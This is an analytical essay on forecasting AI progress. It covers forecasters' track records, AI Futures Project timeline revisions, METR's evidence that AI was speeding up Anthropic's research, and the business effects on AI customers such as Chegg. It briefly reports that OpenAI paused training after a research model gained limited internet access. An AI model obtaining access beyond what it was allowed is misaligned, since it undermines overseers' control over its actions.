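Several forecasters who overestimated AI's progress on benchmarks in 2025 underestimated its progress in 2026. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her forecast for software tasks in 2026 was too low. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, reports that agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. A few months earlier, progress had been slower than the group's scenario predicted.

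Todd's errors don't fit this pattern. His early forecasts were too low, and he says he was doing better in 2026. It is too early to tell whether AI Digest's respondents fit it, because the site's second survey covers the end of 2026. In the first survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later, so a strong general view of AI seems to have helped little with one-year forecasts.

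The State of AI Report's record also got worse, from five correct predictions out of ten in its 2024 edition to two out of ten in 2025. The number of wrong predictions stayed at three, while the number of partly correct ones rose from two to five. Partly correct predictions had the right direction but some detail wrong, such as the size of an event or the company involved. With only ten predictions a year, the decline could be due to chance.

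The errors changed direction, so a simple correction would not have helped. Suppose a planner saw in early 2026 that informed forecasters had overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and so lowered those forecasters' predictions for coding agents. This would have made the next error larger.

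## Long-range forecasts and what could change the trend

One-year forecasts of AI have missed in both directions, mostly because forecasters misjudged the pace. A forecast for five or ten years ahead might do better if the direction is clear and the exact pace matters less. Few detailed forecasts that far ahead are old enough to check, but one reached its target date in 2026.

### What Kokotajlo expected of 2026

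In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*. He guessed how AI would develop over the next year, treated that guess as fact, and then guessed what would happen the year after. He later used the same method in *AI 2027*, as its lead author. Collier (2026) went back through the 2021 essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

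| Set in | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Training a top model costs over $100 million, and revenue covers it | Both came true |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chip restrictions | The fight began in 2022 |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | It got worse |
| 2024–26 | AI propaganda helps split the internet into separate partisan systems | It did not |
| 2025 | Developers care less about bigger models than about letting models work longer before answering | Reasoning models and agents did this |
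| 2026 | AI assistants arrive, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Assistants arrived, and more than a billion people use AI |

Kokotajlo was best at predicting the order in which the technology would develop. He expected chatbots first, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of agents that check each other's work. At each stage he asked what the obvious next step was, and he says he was lucky to get the exact years right.

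He was less accurate about how developers would build agents. He expected them to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. An investor who read the essay in 2021 and bought a company that made game-playing AI could have lost money despite being right about agents.

He also expected new chip factories to open much sooner than they did. Collier suggested that people with bold views on AI tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. They may both be right, since an app can spread much faster than anyone can build a factory.

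The essay is good evidence that one person could predict the outline of AI's development five years ahead. It is weaker evidence about forecasters in general. Kokotajlo graded himself, many of his predictions had no numbers, and people still discuss the essay because it did so well.

Five years may also contain more change now than they did in 2021. Claude Fable 5 scores 36 ECI points higher than GPT-4 and came out a little over three years later. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the next five years would add 70 points. Kokotajlo similarly counts technological transitions instead of years. *AI 2027* forecasts fewer years ahead than his 2021 essay but includes more transitions, so he thinks it may be the harder forecast.

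### How far the dates move

In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that when the scenario came out, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AGI could arrive decades from now but can't arrive before today, which stretches the range of possible dates toward later years.

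In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a later example, Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI would at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, changed its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. It uses two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher, the later milestone, is an AI good enough that the company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The table shows Kokotajlo's median forecasts where the group gave them.

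| Forecast made | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | – | Probably during 2027 |

A company that planned in January for an Automated Coder in late 2029 would have lost two years of lead time by August, based on one forecaster's August median. His colleagues' August medians were later: January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

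New measurements caused only part of the April change. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays at four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by just over six months (4 × log₂ 3). No benchmark measures what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, so that half-year depends on his judgement.

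In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that avoids this problem. It starts from coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If U − 1 doubles every d months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U*, the wait is

d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20, which together give 21 months, or May 2028. The forecast depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

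In November, less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their main reason was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, from which they calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three.

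The group's methods still gave dates more than a year apart. One simple extrapolation, based on growth in the uplift reported by AI company staff, gave mid-2028, and several others gave dates in the second half of 2027. The group's full model, limited to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. The group published quickly because it considered the news urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

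The same evidence suggested that AI-driven acceleration was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but that progress was behind on most of the scenario's measurable predictions. In August the group estimated that progress was moving at 70–90% of the pace the scenario had predicted.

Other forecasters have also moved their predicted dates much earlier. Ord reproduces a chart from Metaculus, a prediction website, in which the average forecast wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. If the forecasters had kept to their original date, the wait would have fallen only to about 45 years.

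### If AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project moved its dates by so much because of a possible feedback loop, in which better AI helps researchers build better AI. If the loop speeds up progress once, the trend line becomes steeper but stays straight. If every improvement speeds up progress again, the line curves upwards.

Suppose AI is now progressing at twice its historical rate. If it keeps that pace, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles every year, they will bring 2 + 4 + 8, or 14 years' worth. If it falls back to the old rate, they will bring three. Someone planning for 2029 has to account for these differences, which are small over the next quarter.

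METR's assessment is the best public evidence that the loop has started. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

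METR's broader judgement also drew on the redacted evidence, and it could tell readers only where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. METR had not tried the unreleased models and relied on records and interviews. It warned that Anthropic's fairly slow progress before late 2025 might make the later speed-up look larger. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the usual rate, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

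The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but said it had no decisive evidence. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

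In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. But Cotra explains how a twelvefold gain for researchers could be consistent with a twofold gain in overall progress. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and their growth rates add. Suppose each normally contributes half. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as usual for the total to double, because ½ × 3 + ½ = 2.

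Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour, L, and compute for experiments, K. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that research output is proportional to √(L × K). Tripling output with the same compute then requires nine times the labour. Her own range was four to nine times, but she raised it to around ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first and so need more and more labour to keep up the new pace.

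The feedback might also fade at this last step, because progress will slow again if ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, though Mowshowitz says that Anthropic redacted this analysis too. AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but that extrapolation rests on about a year of data from one company.

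Public information about how much AI is speeding up AI research can also lag behind what the developer knows. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings, so investors had a direct interest in the difference between the two versions.

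### If current methods reach their limits

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued for an S-shaped curve. They fitted it to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models up to November 2025 and estimated that the inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

This simple S-curve reaches exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, and the curve fits the data closely, so the ceiling can't be much above twice GPT-5's time horizon, which is about four and a half hours on METR's original tasks or seven on the revised ones. The curve failed within months. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a very wide interval, and by May it was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

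Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model, which has lasted longer. It treats a time horizon, h, as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r).

Here b is the ability of the underlying language model, r is its reasoning quality, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data. Both b and r follow S-curves. Ge and colleagues proved that multiplying several S-curves, spaced out in time, can produce growth that looks exponential until the last one flattens. They estimate that the ability of the underlying models passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

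On past data, the simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. The S-curve was fitted to minimise errors in the time horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted its line to their logarithms, which keeps percentage errors small.

Measurements from after July are a better test, and so far they show no general plateau. METR's assessment found that Anthropic was still improving at about twice its earlier rate in October, and in METR's November update some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Epoch AI also found acceleration on most of its measures, but that was in April, before the two forecasts diverged. The nearest to contrary evidence is Naam's observation that time horizons on OpenAI's internal work grew slowly between June and October. Five months is a short test, and because METR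 changed its tasks, the newest results are hard to place on the original curve.

The model still shows what the straight line assumes. If gains from each technology eventually level off, growth stays exponential only while new technologies keep taking over. Reasoning took over from larger language models in 2024, and AI that does research may be taking over from reasoning now. Ge and colleagues say the data alone can't show whether another breakthrough of that size is coming.

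### If developers slow down on purpose

People could also deliberately change the trend. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) had reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning in August.

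In November, Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the delay would last at least six weeks, until January, while the company improved its security and alignment. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later.

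Two or three days is about 6% of six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which probably explains part of the difference. Neither company's pauses would be visible on a chart covering several years.

They could matter much more to a customer. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If the invoice start-up had planned to launch its delivery-note reader on Anthropic's next model, it would now be waiting for better filters, even if the long-term trend had barely changed.

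A longer pause across the whole industry could change the trend. Lifland and colleagues want one, followed by an international agreement, but their 2027 forecast assumes no substantial slowdown. Whether one happens depends on governments and rival companies, whose decisions are hard to predict from past benchmark scores.

### The case for later dates and wider ranges

Some researchers expect AI to transform the economy much later, even without a pause. Ord cites Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Erdil argues that progress needs compute for experiments as well as clever researchers, and that the wider economy has to make many complementary changes before it gets the full benefit of better AI. More ideas can't replace all of these.

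METR's assessment is the strongest reply to the first half of that argument, since Anthropic sped up without training compute growing any faster. It is a weak reply to the second half, because Anthropic can change how its own researchers work within weeks, while a hospital or a bank may need years. Kokotajlo foresaw the software well but expected the chip factories too early, which also counts in Erdil's favour.

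Ord argues that when well-informed experts have disagreed for so long, a reasonable person should spread their forecast over a wide range of dates. He forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He also points out that the experts' forecasts overlap more than their medians suggest. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave very different median dates for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs, but each of them gave real weight to the years the others favoured.

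Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was 2027 a few years ago, had moved to 2030 by early 2026 and then moved back towards 2027. Anyone relying on a forecast that has moved back and forth like this has good reason to allow a wide margin around it. There is still a case for giving old disagreements less weight when new evidence arrives. Ord wrote before METR's assessment, which persuaded the AI Futures Project to put most of its probability for a Superhuman AI Researcher on a single year, and that forecast may turn out to be right.

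Long projects can still be worth starting when the arrival date of transformative AI is very uncertain. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving before then. So a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, and may be the best use of an author's time.

The invoice start-up could apply the same reasoning to a five-year project, such as connecting its product to hundreds of suppliers' accounting systems. By Ord's odds, the project would probably pay off before AI transformed its market. By the AI Futures Project's odds, there is a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all its customers' office work will exist before 2028, when the project would barely have begun. Both expect AI to become far more capable, but the founders would need to know whose date is closer.

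## Why a regular average gives companies irregular surprises

Even if the founders of the invoice start-up knew exactly how fast frontier models would improve, their business could still change suddenly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) averages over many tests, and its record combines the best work of several developers. A company depends on a few tasks, one or two suppliers and its own customers, none of which has to follow the average.

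### Releases come in steps

The record score rises only when somebody releases a better model, so the straight line on Epoch AI's chart runs through a series of steps. These are the six most recent steps in its data, which run to mid-August 2026.

| Record-setting model | Released | Days since previous record | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 November 2025 | 42 | 2.8 |
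| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 23 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 47 | 0.8 |

The five gaps between records since Gemini 3 Pro average 41 days, so a three-month project would span about two new records on average. But the longest of these gaps was more than twice the shortest, and the largest gain in score was four times the smallest. Over the longer period since September 2024, gaps have ranged from 16 to 104 days. By mid-August, no model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5, although the trend line was already two points above its score.

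A company that buys from a single developer sees larger steps than these. Google's best score was 154.6 in February 2026 and didn't rise until 13 August, when Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 157.1. By 23 October, Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A company that built only on Google's models would have had six months without progress, then more than seven months' worth of progress at the average rate in ten weeks.

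Part of that jump may come from the index, which estimates all the models' scores together, so new results can change old scores. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's newsletter. But a two-point revision would leave most of Google's nine-point rise. The industry's record rose fairly smoothly through those months because OpenAI and Anthropic were setting it while Google's best score stayed flat.

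### How quickly customers change models

Some customers avoid being tied to one supplier by switching often. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs an AI Gateway that passes developers' requests to models from many suppliers. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports from Vercel's data that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. A model that lost half its traffic every six weeks would have about 5% left after six months.

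The developers who use the gateway are probably not typical, because they chose a service that makes switching models easy. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* describes tens of trillions of tokens passing through applications and agents, with the heaviest workloads using more than 30 models on average. A hospital with a contract for one model would not appear in the data. CXM World (2026) also points out that Vercel sells the infrastructure companies need if they mix suppliers, so the finding helps its business.

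Companies also sometimes have to switch models. On 15 June, Heroku (2026), another hosting company, marked several models for withdrawal and set 15 July as the date after which requests to them would fail. Customers had a month to switch, whether or not the replacement suited their work.

It is hard to guess which model customers will move to. Vercel reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went from less than 1% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway in April 2026 to second place, behind Anthropic, by July. Google's share of the tokens used for personal assistants fell by more than half in one month, and most of that share went to DeepSeek. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that more than twice the share of teams tried Jev on its first day as had tried any other recent model, although its developer, TypeSafe AI, has never held the ECI record.

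A developer may also run out of capacity to serve a popular model. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). A start-up that had chosen Kimi K3 for its quality and price might have been unable to buy it from Moonshot that week.

The invoice start-up could probably change models by editing a line of code. It would then have to check that the new model reads a smudged 7 correctly and leaves a missing field blank instead of guessing. If it changed models every six weeks, it would run these checks eight or nine times a year.

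### What an index leaves out

The start-up can't tell from a higher overall score whether a model has improved at the start-up's own task. When GPT-6 Astra took the top ECI score with 166, it also set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's separate index for mathematics. But it scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A software company that switched to GPT-6 Astra because of its overall score could have ended up with a model that was worse at programming.

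A model with a top overall score may also fall short on real tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November on a test of six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two in the title, which had the highest ECI scores.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had both averaged 65% in October. That round had only 11 tasks, so getting full marks instead of zero on one task would change a model's average by about nine points. The tie therefore doesn't show that the two models would do equally well at reading delivery notes.

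A broader test from the research firm SemiAnalysis covers 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on this test but called it bad at software engineering. An invoice company can't tell from either test which model would serve it better.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores and usefulness diverge. Researchers often design benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. Researchers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. METR's November finding that models still lag at judging research designs fits the second reason, the preference for easily graded tasks.

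The remaining weaknesses are also becoming harder to describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These gaps no longer come from simple errors or invented facts. A company can easily catch an invented invoice number, but if the model makes a reasonable-looking decision to ignore a late delivery, the company may discover the weakness only after customers complain.

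The score also leaves out speed. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. For a company whose customers are waiting, the shorter time could matter more than the extra seven points.

### When a supplier becomes a competitor

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, and create and test a website. Other companies sell software for each of these jobs, and many of them buy their models from OpenAI.

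Kevin Weil argued in 2025 that OpenAI would never have enough people to build most possible products. A general agent weakens that argument. If it can read a delivery note, open the customer's accounting program and fill in the form, it provides the start-up's feature without OpenAI having planned it or assigned a team to invoices. A customer that already pays for the agent can try this at little extra cost. The start-up would then have to sell what the agent lacks, such as links to suppliers' systems or a promise to pay for mistakes.

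The same release may also make the start-up's product better and cheaper to run. The founders could correctly forecast the model's abilities and still not know whether the release would raise or lower their profits, because that would depend on how many customers noticed they could do without the start-up.

Suppliers increasingly offer finished work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises professional documents that match industry standards, and interactive web design, at lower cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had been out for little more than a week, at 5% of the cost. Kan and colleagues found Astra weak at software engineering, so the claim may not hold for every kind of task, but a customer comparing prices that week had a new reason to wait.

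### How soon rivals catch up

A supplier's lead over its rivals is short, which helps its customers but also those customers' competitors. According to Stanford HAI (2026), four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Under the usual formula for Arena's chess-style ratings, the 22-point gap between first-place Anthropic and fourth-place OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time.

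Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
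| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag also moves in steps, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

How far behind an open-weight model seems depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the ECI since January 2026, but six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the lag on private tests may be closer to what a customer would see with its own documents.

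Even ten months is a short time for the start-up to hold an advantage that comes only from a better model. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 to Opus's 58 on one widely used index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A rival using Kimi could read delivery notes slightly less well and charge much less.

Customers have already moved much of their routine work to open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that these models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April to 36% in July and 56% in August, though they received only 14% of August spending. At those shares, the average token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. A supplier that forecast its revenue from total token use would have missed this shift.

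### Chegg from 2023 to 2026

Chegg, an American company that sells homework help by subscription, shows how long the effects of a new model can take to appear. In April 2023 it announced a study assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Two weeks later it told investors that it was gaining fewer new customers because of ChatGPT, another OpenAI product, and its shares lost nearly half their value in a day.

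Revenue fell much more slowly at first. The table compares the same quarter, July to September, in each year, using Chegg's reported results.

| Third quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $164.7 million | – |
| 2023 | $157.9 million | −4% |
| 2024 | $136.6 million | −13% |
| 2025 | $77.7 million | −43% |
| 2026 | $46.5 million | −40% |

Someone who predicted in May 2023 that AI would ruin Chegg's main business was right about the direction. But if they had expected revenue to halve within a year, they would have been more than a year too early. Investors could sell without knowing when revenue would fall, but Chegg's managers needed to know to decide how many people to employ in 2024.

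Students switching to chatbots is only one possible cause of Chegg's decline. Revenue had jumped by 57% in 2020, when the pandemic moved classes online, and had slipped by about 1% in 2022, though ChatGPT launched only at the end of that year, so some decline was likely even without chatbots. In 2024, Google also began to show AI-written answers above its search results. Chegg sued Google in February 2025, saying that these answers kept students from visiting Chegg's site. This is also an effect of AI, but Chegg would have missed it if it had watched only chatbots.

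Comparing Chegg's two divisions helps to roughly separate the effect of AI from company-wide problems. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) reports that revenue from Academic Services, which includes homework help, halved from $60.2 million to $30 million in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Revenue from Chegg Skilling, which sells job training, fell by only 6%. Bad management or a weak economy should have hurt both divisions, so most of the academic decline probably came from something specific to that division. Chegg blames lower site traffic, fewer subscribers and wider use of AI services, and says AI also reduced the traffic. The comparison can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of AI answers in search, and Skilling may also have lost customers to AI.

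Chegg's revenue was fairly predictable one quarter ahead, even while its business was collapsing. In August 2026 the company forecast third-quarter revenue of about $43.5 million, and analysts expected $48.3 million, according to StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026). Actual revenue was 7% above the company's forecast and 4% below the analysts'. Both forecasts were easier to make because the quarter was already more than a month old.

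### Why customers change more slowly than models

Chegg's customers were individual students who could leave without asking anyone, yet most of the damage took two years to show. Organisations usually take longer. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centres on this delay. It distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, people's use of those products, and the changes organisations make to benefit from them. Fast progress in methods does not make the later stages equally fast.

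Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings, rearranged the machines and trained workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers want evidence before they allow its use.

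They also distrust simple counts of users. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. But the same research estimated that people used it for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user, even if they haven't changed how they work.

Revenue is better evidence than user counts against the claim that nearly all organisations are still waiting to redesign their work, because customers have to want AI enough to pay for it. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, which would be hard to explain if the claim were true.

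They could do so, however, if a minority of customers bought a great deal. Most American establishments had not yet adopted AI in the spring of 2026, and Kan and colleagues say its impact across the economy is very uneven. They add that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Total revenue can therefore grow quickly even though the typical accounts department has barely started using AI.

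Revenue can also understate growth in AI use. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said the company cut its AI spending nearly in half while its use of AI kept rising, according to CXM World. If many customers did the same, AI suppliers' revenue could stall while adoption continued.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that organisations change more slowly than models, but their estimate of decades may be too long for some industries. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start, with nothing to redesign, and take customers from older ones. The invoice start-up's customers are probably somewhere in between. A customer may take a year to approve an AI agent and then move all its invoices to it at once, so the start-up could see almost no change in demand for a year and then lose the entire account in a month.

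### Which steps a company can forecast

The table ranks the steps from easiest to hardest to forecast. The middle column gives a forecast that would have held up on the evidence so far.

| Step | Forecast that would have held up | What would have remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A better frontier model appears | Within 15 weeks of the last record | Which developer, and how large a gain |
| Open-weight rivals match it on public tests | Within about six months | How well they do on private work |
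| Organisations adopt AI | More do so each year | The pace in a particular industry |
| A particular task improves | Code and mathematics before judgement | Whether one company's task is now good enough |
| A supplier's model replaces a product | Homework help would lose sales | In which year |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A company that sells to software developers has better evidence about adoption than one that sells to hospitals, and a company whose task resembles a benchmark can better predict when AI will be able to do it. The last row is the hardest to predict because it depends on the others. A model has to become good enough at the product's main task, its price has to be low enough, and customers have to notice and make the effort to leave.

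Some steps are hard to forecast but easy to detect once they happen. The start-up can keep a few thousand old delivery notes with known answers, run every new model on them the day it comes out, and find out within hours whether it does the task better than earlier models. Lost demand takes longer to detect, because a customer on an annual contract can start testing a general agent in February and say nothing until the renewal is due in December.

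## Commitments made before the facts are known

Noticing a change quickly helps a company only if it can still change what it has bought. The invoice start-up can switch models within days. A company that has reserved a data centre must pay for it whether or not customers arrive, so the longer the lead time, the more a wrong forecast can cost. Anthropic's compute purchases are a well-documented case because the company had to publish its accounts in 2026 before selling shares to the public.

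### How much compute to buy for 2027

In his February interview with Patel, Amodei said it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so early in 2026 he had to decide how much compute Anthropic would have at the end of 2027. The company's annualised revenue (about a month's sales scaled up to a full year) was roughly $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years of that growth would take it to $1 trillion. But he said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year and its revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

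Amodei thought slower growth or a year's delay would be just as fatal to Anthropic, and the shortfall would be even larger. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill. If tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. Amodei thought the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but Anthropic could not have survived the same error in a revenue forecast.

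The $800 billion example assumes that a company spends all its expected revenue on compute. Amodei's simplified model of the industry leaves more room for error. A developer in this model pays $100 billion a year for compute, using half of the compute to serve customers and the other half for research and training. Customers pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion, so revenue could fall by a third before the developer lost money. Researchers also get the spare compute when demand is low and give some up when demand is high. This absorbs part of the forecasting error, but the extra research doesn't help pay for that year's compute.

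Amodei chose to buy less than the trend implied, accepting that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers. He said its purchases would cover strong growth but not "the full 10x a year". Some rivals were spending far more. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Google's parent company up to $185 billion. Both have large businesses outside AI that could cover the losses from a mistake.

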